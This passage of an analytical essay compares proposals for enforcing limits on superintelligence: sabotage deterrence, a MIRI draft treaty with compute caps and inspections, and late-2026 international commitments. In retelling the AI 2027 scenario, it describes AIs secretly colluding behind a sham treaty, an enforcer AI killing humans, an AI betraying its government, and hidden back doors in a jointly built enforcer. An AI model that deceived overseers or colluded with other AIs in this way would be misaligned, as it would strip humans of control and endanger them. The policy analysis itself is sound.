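Like Bostrom, Carlsmith doubts that competition's past success is a good reason to let it continue. He imagines a small fish that creates a middle-sized fish, which eats it. The middle-sized fish may be glad that the small fish created it, but would be unwise to create a big fish. Humans are in a similar position, since competition produced them and may now produce something stronger.

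Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require considerable limits on competition, at least where agents value growth for its own sake, even though imposing those limits is dangerous. He thinks a locust world might turn out acceptable, with a mix of good and bad like nature today, but that it could plausibly be so bad that nobody should simply let it happen. The argument is strongest for preventing a few kinds of agent early, when doing so takes little force. It is much weaker for a body with general power to decide which values may spread, because that body could make the same mistake everywhere, with nobody left to correct it.

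## Proposed enforcers for a world of several AI powers

An enforcer with a single task would have less scope for such mistakes. Two proposals from 2025 give governments the single task of stopping anyone from building an AI that could overpower everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on rival states threatening to disable one another's most dangerous projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would ban such projects everywhere. MIRI's leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The enforcer in the fictional forecast AI 2027 has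 much wider authority. In that story, two rival powers replace their own AI systems with one that their AIs designed together to keep the peace.

| | Mutual deterrence | Treaty body | Treaty-enforcing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as defection | A bid to dominate the others through AI | Training or research beyond agreed limits | Taking more than the treaty allows |
| Who detects it | Each state's spies, and perhaps later inspectors | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | The AI |
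| Who punishes | Any state that feels threatened | The members, with force as a last resort | The AI |
| What follows a first small breach | A warning or minor sabotage | Questions, then perhaps an inspection | Immediate correction |
| Who restrains the punisher | Rivals that could escalate in turn | The two leading powers | Nobody, once it is in control |

### Threats to disable a rival's project

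If only one state had superintelligence, it might soon have weapons that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect powerful states to sabotage any project that seems close to either outcome. They propose making sabotage a predictable threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, so that states avoid such projects.

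The clearest act of defection under this proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. Other states would respond first by spying on the project, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres. Further escalation would mean a wider conflict. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists energy infrastructure among the possible targets of a physical attack.

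States can punish small breaches more easily when they have mild responses available. If a state lost 0.5 by carrying out a minor act of sabotage, instead of the 3 in the earlier example, it would gain by responding even to a single violation that did a harm of 1.

However, an offender may not learn anything from covert sabotage, because engineers whose training run fails might blame a software fault and try again. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. That is plausible for a state that already expects sabotage. But they also argue that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival realises it was attacked.

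Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas these states would act before a rival's project succeeded. Their threat therefore works only while projects are vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja think projects are vulnerable because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

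*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary security, because measures against thieves and terrorists also help keep out foreign saboteurs.

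Another objection is that sabotage is too mild to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, and his colleagues point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed. Suppose a project costs 5 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Racing is then worthwhile unless sabotage works at least 95 percent of the time. If the saboteurs also imposed losses of 100, for example through trade sanctions, a success rate of 47.5 percent would be enough to deter racing.

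Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined state, which would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose methods that alarm its rivals less. Sabotage can also stop a project that the threat failed to deter. But if each attempt has a 10 percent chance of surviving sabotage, a state is more likely than not to succeed within seven attempts.

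Several critics argue that the proposal lacks clear red lines. AI progress is gradual, so a laboratory might let AI do 90 percent of its research, then 95, then 99, while a few people still approved the results. No step would amount to fully autonomous research, and a state could get as close to it as it liked by moving in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to find out where the limit is. But laboratories make small advances in AI research all the time and have a commercial reason to continue, whereas nobody shuts down a country's power grid as part of normal business.

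Other states also need time to notice a recursion and stop it. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If spies needed 30 days to discover a recursion and another 30 to prepare sabotage, they would be ready with about four months to spare if the recursion took six months, but too late if it took six weeks.

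States that know this might attack on weak evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say it comes from the race for superintelligence, which would produce the same fears without their proposal. They expect the fear of sabotage to make states more willing to accept inspections, because mutual visibility is safer than a secret race. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests AI-assisted inspections and off-switches that several states control jointly. On this view, deterrence has to hold only for some years, until states can move to a verifiable agreement.

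Deterrence of this kind would do little for humans if AI powers already ran the world. Each of the four powers would stop the others from becoming dominant, but none would have a reason to respond if another stopped supporting the people inside its borders.

### A treaty with inspectors

Scher and colleagues would replace the vague red line with limits on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission. Developers could add at most 10²³ operations of further training to a model that existed before the treaty. These limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

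The treaty also limits hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Under realistic but favourable conditions, 16 of these chips carry out about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

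Governments would have 120 days to find their larger groups of chips, gather them in declared facilities and give the treaty's technical body a list of them. Inspectors could then use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owners had described it honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

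New chips would be easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Members would rely on their own intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers to find secret projects, and would offer the whistleblowers asylum.

Small secret data centres would be the hardest to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s but are unsure whether agencies could locate one with 1,000. At the speed given above, 1,000 chips would reach the banned level in 12 days. They would have cost about $31 million in 2025, which many companies could afford.

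A higher limit on training would be easier to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four limit training, and three of those start their bans at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. A thousand hidden chips would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷, so a cheat would have to build a site large enough for others to find. But a higher limit would also allow much more powerful models.

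Better training methods would gradually undermine any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, which 16 chips could complete in nine days. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council agreed.

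The draft mostly controls the training of new models, because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could speed up AI research much by themselves. Models have improved a great deal since. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would take more invasive monitoring.

### How the treaty handles a breach

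A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was inadequate, the Executive Council could call for an inspection, and the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a breach, it could require extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These include sabotage, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

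At first, the council would consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto. This makes the treaty stricter on training runs, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing any run above 10²² operations, so either country can stop a run it finds suspicious. But the council also needs consensus to order an inspection or rule that a breach has occurred, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American site, much as it has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court. The treaty might deal quickly with small breaches by most countries but never address those by the United States or China.

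For serious breaches, however, any member with credible evidence may take protective action without the council's approval. The other members promise not to retaliate if the action is necessary and proportionate. The council reviews the action afterwards but again needs consensus to condemn it. So if China or the United States broke the treaty, the other would again have to rely on threatening sabotage. But it would have much better information than without a treaty, because it would know where most of the chips were and could treat a refused inspection as a warning.

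Other governments would have little control over the two leading powers. These governments could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but only the council could change the treaty. The council might admit more members later. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence.

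### States that do not sign

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after withdrawing. The treaty is still useful because other countries' restraint matters even if a few more build nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence, however, would have to work everywhere if, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single violation could kill everyone. They estimated in 2025 that the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor might need a couple of years if China paused too.

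Members would refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making machines to outsiders, which would give countries a reason to join. A member could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and giving up or disabling its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. Otherwise a country could join, build up an industry with the other members' help, and then withdraw.

Members could also take protective action against an outsider that tried to build superintelligence. The draft treaty justifies this as self-defence under the United Nations Charter, but lawyers dispute whether self-defence covers a danger that is still distant. A government that never accepted the treaty might see a strike on its data centres as the start of a war. Members could probably threaten a small country credibly, but threatening a nuclear power would be much more dangerous.

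Scher and colleagues mention stronger ways to keep the main powers in the agreement. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large groups of chips, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Such devices would restrain even a very strong state without anyone having to bomb it. But a state planning a war could start it by switching off its rival's computers.

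The treaty would have to come early, because it is meant to prevent AI powers from arising. It relies on people being able to inspect the world's computers and, if necessary, destroy them. If AI systems already ran the armies and carried out the inspections, people could no longer enforce the treaty by themselves.

### An AI that rivals build together

In AI 2027, ordinary diplomacy fails before a joint AI becomes possible. By late summer 2027 in the story, American companies have 70 percent of the world's computing power and China has 10 percent. China wants an arms-control treaty because it fears losing the race. American officials would rather increase their lead, and ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres.

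In the ending where the race continues, both countries develop superintelligent AIs, and the AIs propose a settlement in which they jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce peace between the countries. Each country then replaces its chips with new ones that obey only Consensus-1 and reveal any tampering, and both retire their old chips at the same time.

A government can break an ordinary treaty because it keeps its own computers and weapons. After the exchange, neither side has machines that would help it break the treaty that Consensus-1 enforces. Second-order free riding also disappears, because Consensus-1 does all the punishing. It can correct even a tiny breach immediately, since it already runs the machines an offender would need.

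Neither side has to disarm first, because both can hand over their computing power to Consensus-1 in stages. Suppose each power has 100 units and they agree to hand over 10 each at a time. If one hands over its first 10 and the other refuses, the cheat has 100, its rival has 90 and Consensus-1 has 10, so the cheat is no stronger than the other two together. After five complete rounds, each power has 50 and Consensus-1 has 100, so refusing to continue would be hopeless.

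All this assumes that Consensus-1 is neutral. If it were secretly loyal to one power, that power would in effect control 150 of the 200 units after five rounds. A back door could stay inactive until then, so good behaviour in the early rounds would be weak evidence of neutrality. An AI would also be far harder to inspect than the short programs in which contestants hid cheats in 2015.

Two equally capable makers might find most back doors, because each has a strong reason to look for one that favours the other. But neither has a reason to report a feature that harms only a third party. In AI 2027, the two AIs privately divide the available resources before the public agreement, and the treaty human leaders celebrate is a sham. The Chinese AI accepts a small share because it is weaker. Humans have no part in the real agreement, and Consensus-1 eventually kills them. In the scenario's other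 ending, the Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government during the treaty talks in return for property in distant space.

AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a later scenario in which alignment is slightly easier and the American government reacts somewhat more competently. A commenter on its LessWrong post explains how Consensus-1 would divide space. An AI called Agent-4 could use at most 25 percent of the resources and another, Deep-2, at most 50 percent. Humans would distribute the rest, for example by selling companies the right to mine asteroids. Consensus-1 would have a robotic police force to deal with anyone who took more than the treaty allowed.

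Unlike property law, fixed shares would prevent an AI power from gaining territory by growing faster than the rest. If humans started with a quarter, they would keep it. But each party's share would depend on how strong it was when it signed, and humans might get much less than a quarter if they had nothing to offer by then.

A reader of the AI Futures blog objects that humans would only appear to be in charge of such a system. This objection is hard to answer if humans cannot inspect Consensus-1 themselves, because they would have to ask another AI to inspect it, and the only AIs capable of that might be the ones that built it.

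The makers could reduce the danger by requiring Consensus-1 to stop unless all of them, including humans, renewed its authority every year. They could then correct a mistake, but any party could also threaten to withhold consent unless it got a larger share, which would restart the rivalry.

Humans might be safer with a simpler enforcer, such as the chip licences in the treaty draft. A lock that disables an unlicensed chip has no goals of its own, and human engineers could check how it works. The lock could shut down an AI power, but someone else would first have to discover that the power had cheated a farmer and decide how serious the offence was.

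### International commitments in late 2026

Current international commitments are far weaker than any of these designs. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* names the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text the Dutch government published on Government.nl, acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

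The signatories of the Paris Call promise mechanisms for shutting systems down, outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents. But the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The French safety group CeSIA complains that it lacks effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

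It is hard to say what would count as defection from the Paris Call. A company that skipped an outside test could argue that the test was not appropriate. Alerts about incidents depend largely on companies reporting their own failures, and a company that reports honestly may lose customers to one that keeps quiet. Other signatories could criticise a company that broke its promises, but they have no agreed level of risk to judge it by.

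The greatest weakness is the absence of the United States and China. They are the main rivals in the deterrence proposal, and the MIRI draft relies on them to inspect and punish everyone else. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Trump had several top executives sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. Britain hopes to bring international AI norms in 2027 to the G20, which includes the United States and China, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

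On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a global AI risk management framework within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he called for independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

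Guterres went further the next day at the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also wants governments to hold AI companies accountable, as they do makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology.

Common baselines and tests would help to define and detect defection, but it is less clear who would punish a country that ignored them. The United States and China can each veto binding measures in the Security Council, so the United Nations could hardly punish either of them. A framework without penalties could still be useful if it gave other governments reliable evidence to act on. For instance, they might refuse to buy from a company that failed the tests, although a company with a large enough home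 market could ignore such a boycott.

Participants in the Barbados summit also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries access to computing power. These pools could make a later treaty easier to enforce, because inspectors could watch a few large sites instead of many small ones. Countries that make no chips would also benefit from joining, and could lose that benefit if they broke the rules.

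Scher and colleagues expect any treaty as strict as theirs to come in stages. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI, building on the two countries' 2024 agreement to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. The two countries would then set up secure communication channels and send each other confidential yearly reports on their most dangerous systems. Binding limits on training would come only after that.

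Governments might be able to agree on common baselines within the year that Guterres proposes, but reliable remote monitoring would take longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that competent states could not secretly tamper with. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres, or the owners would have to switch the chips off.
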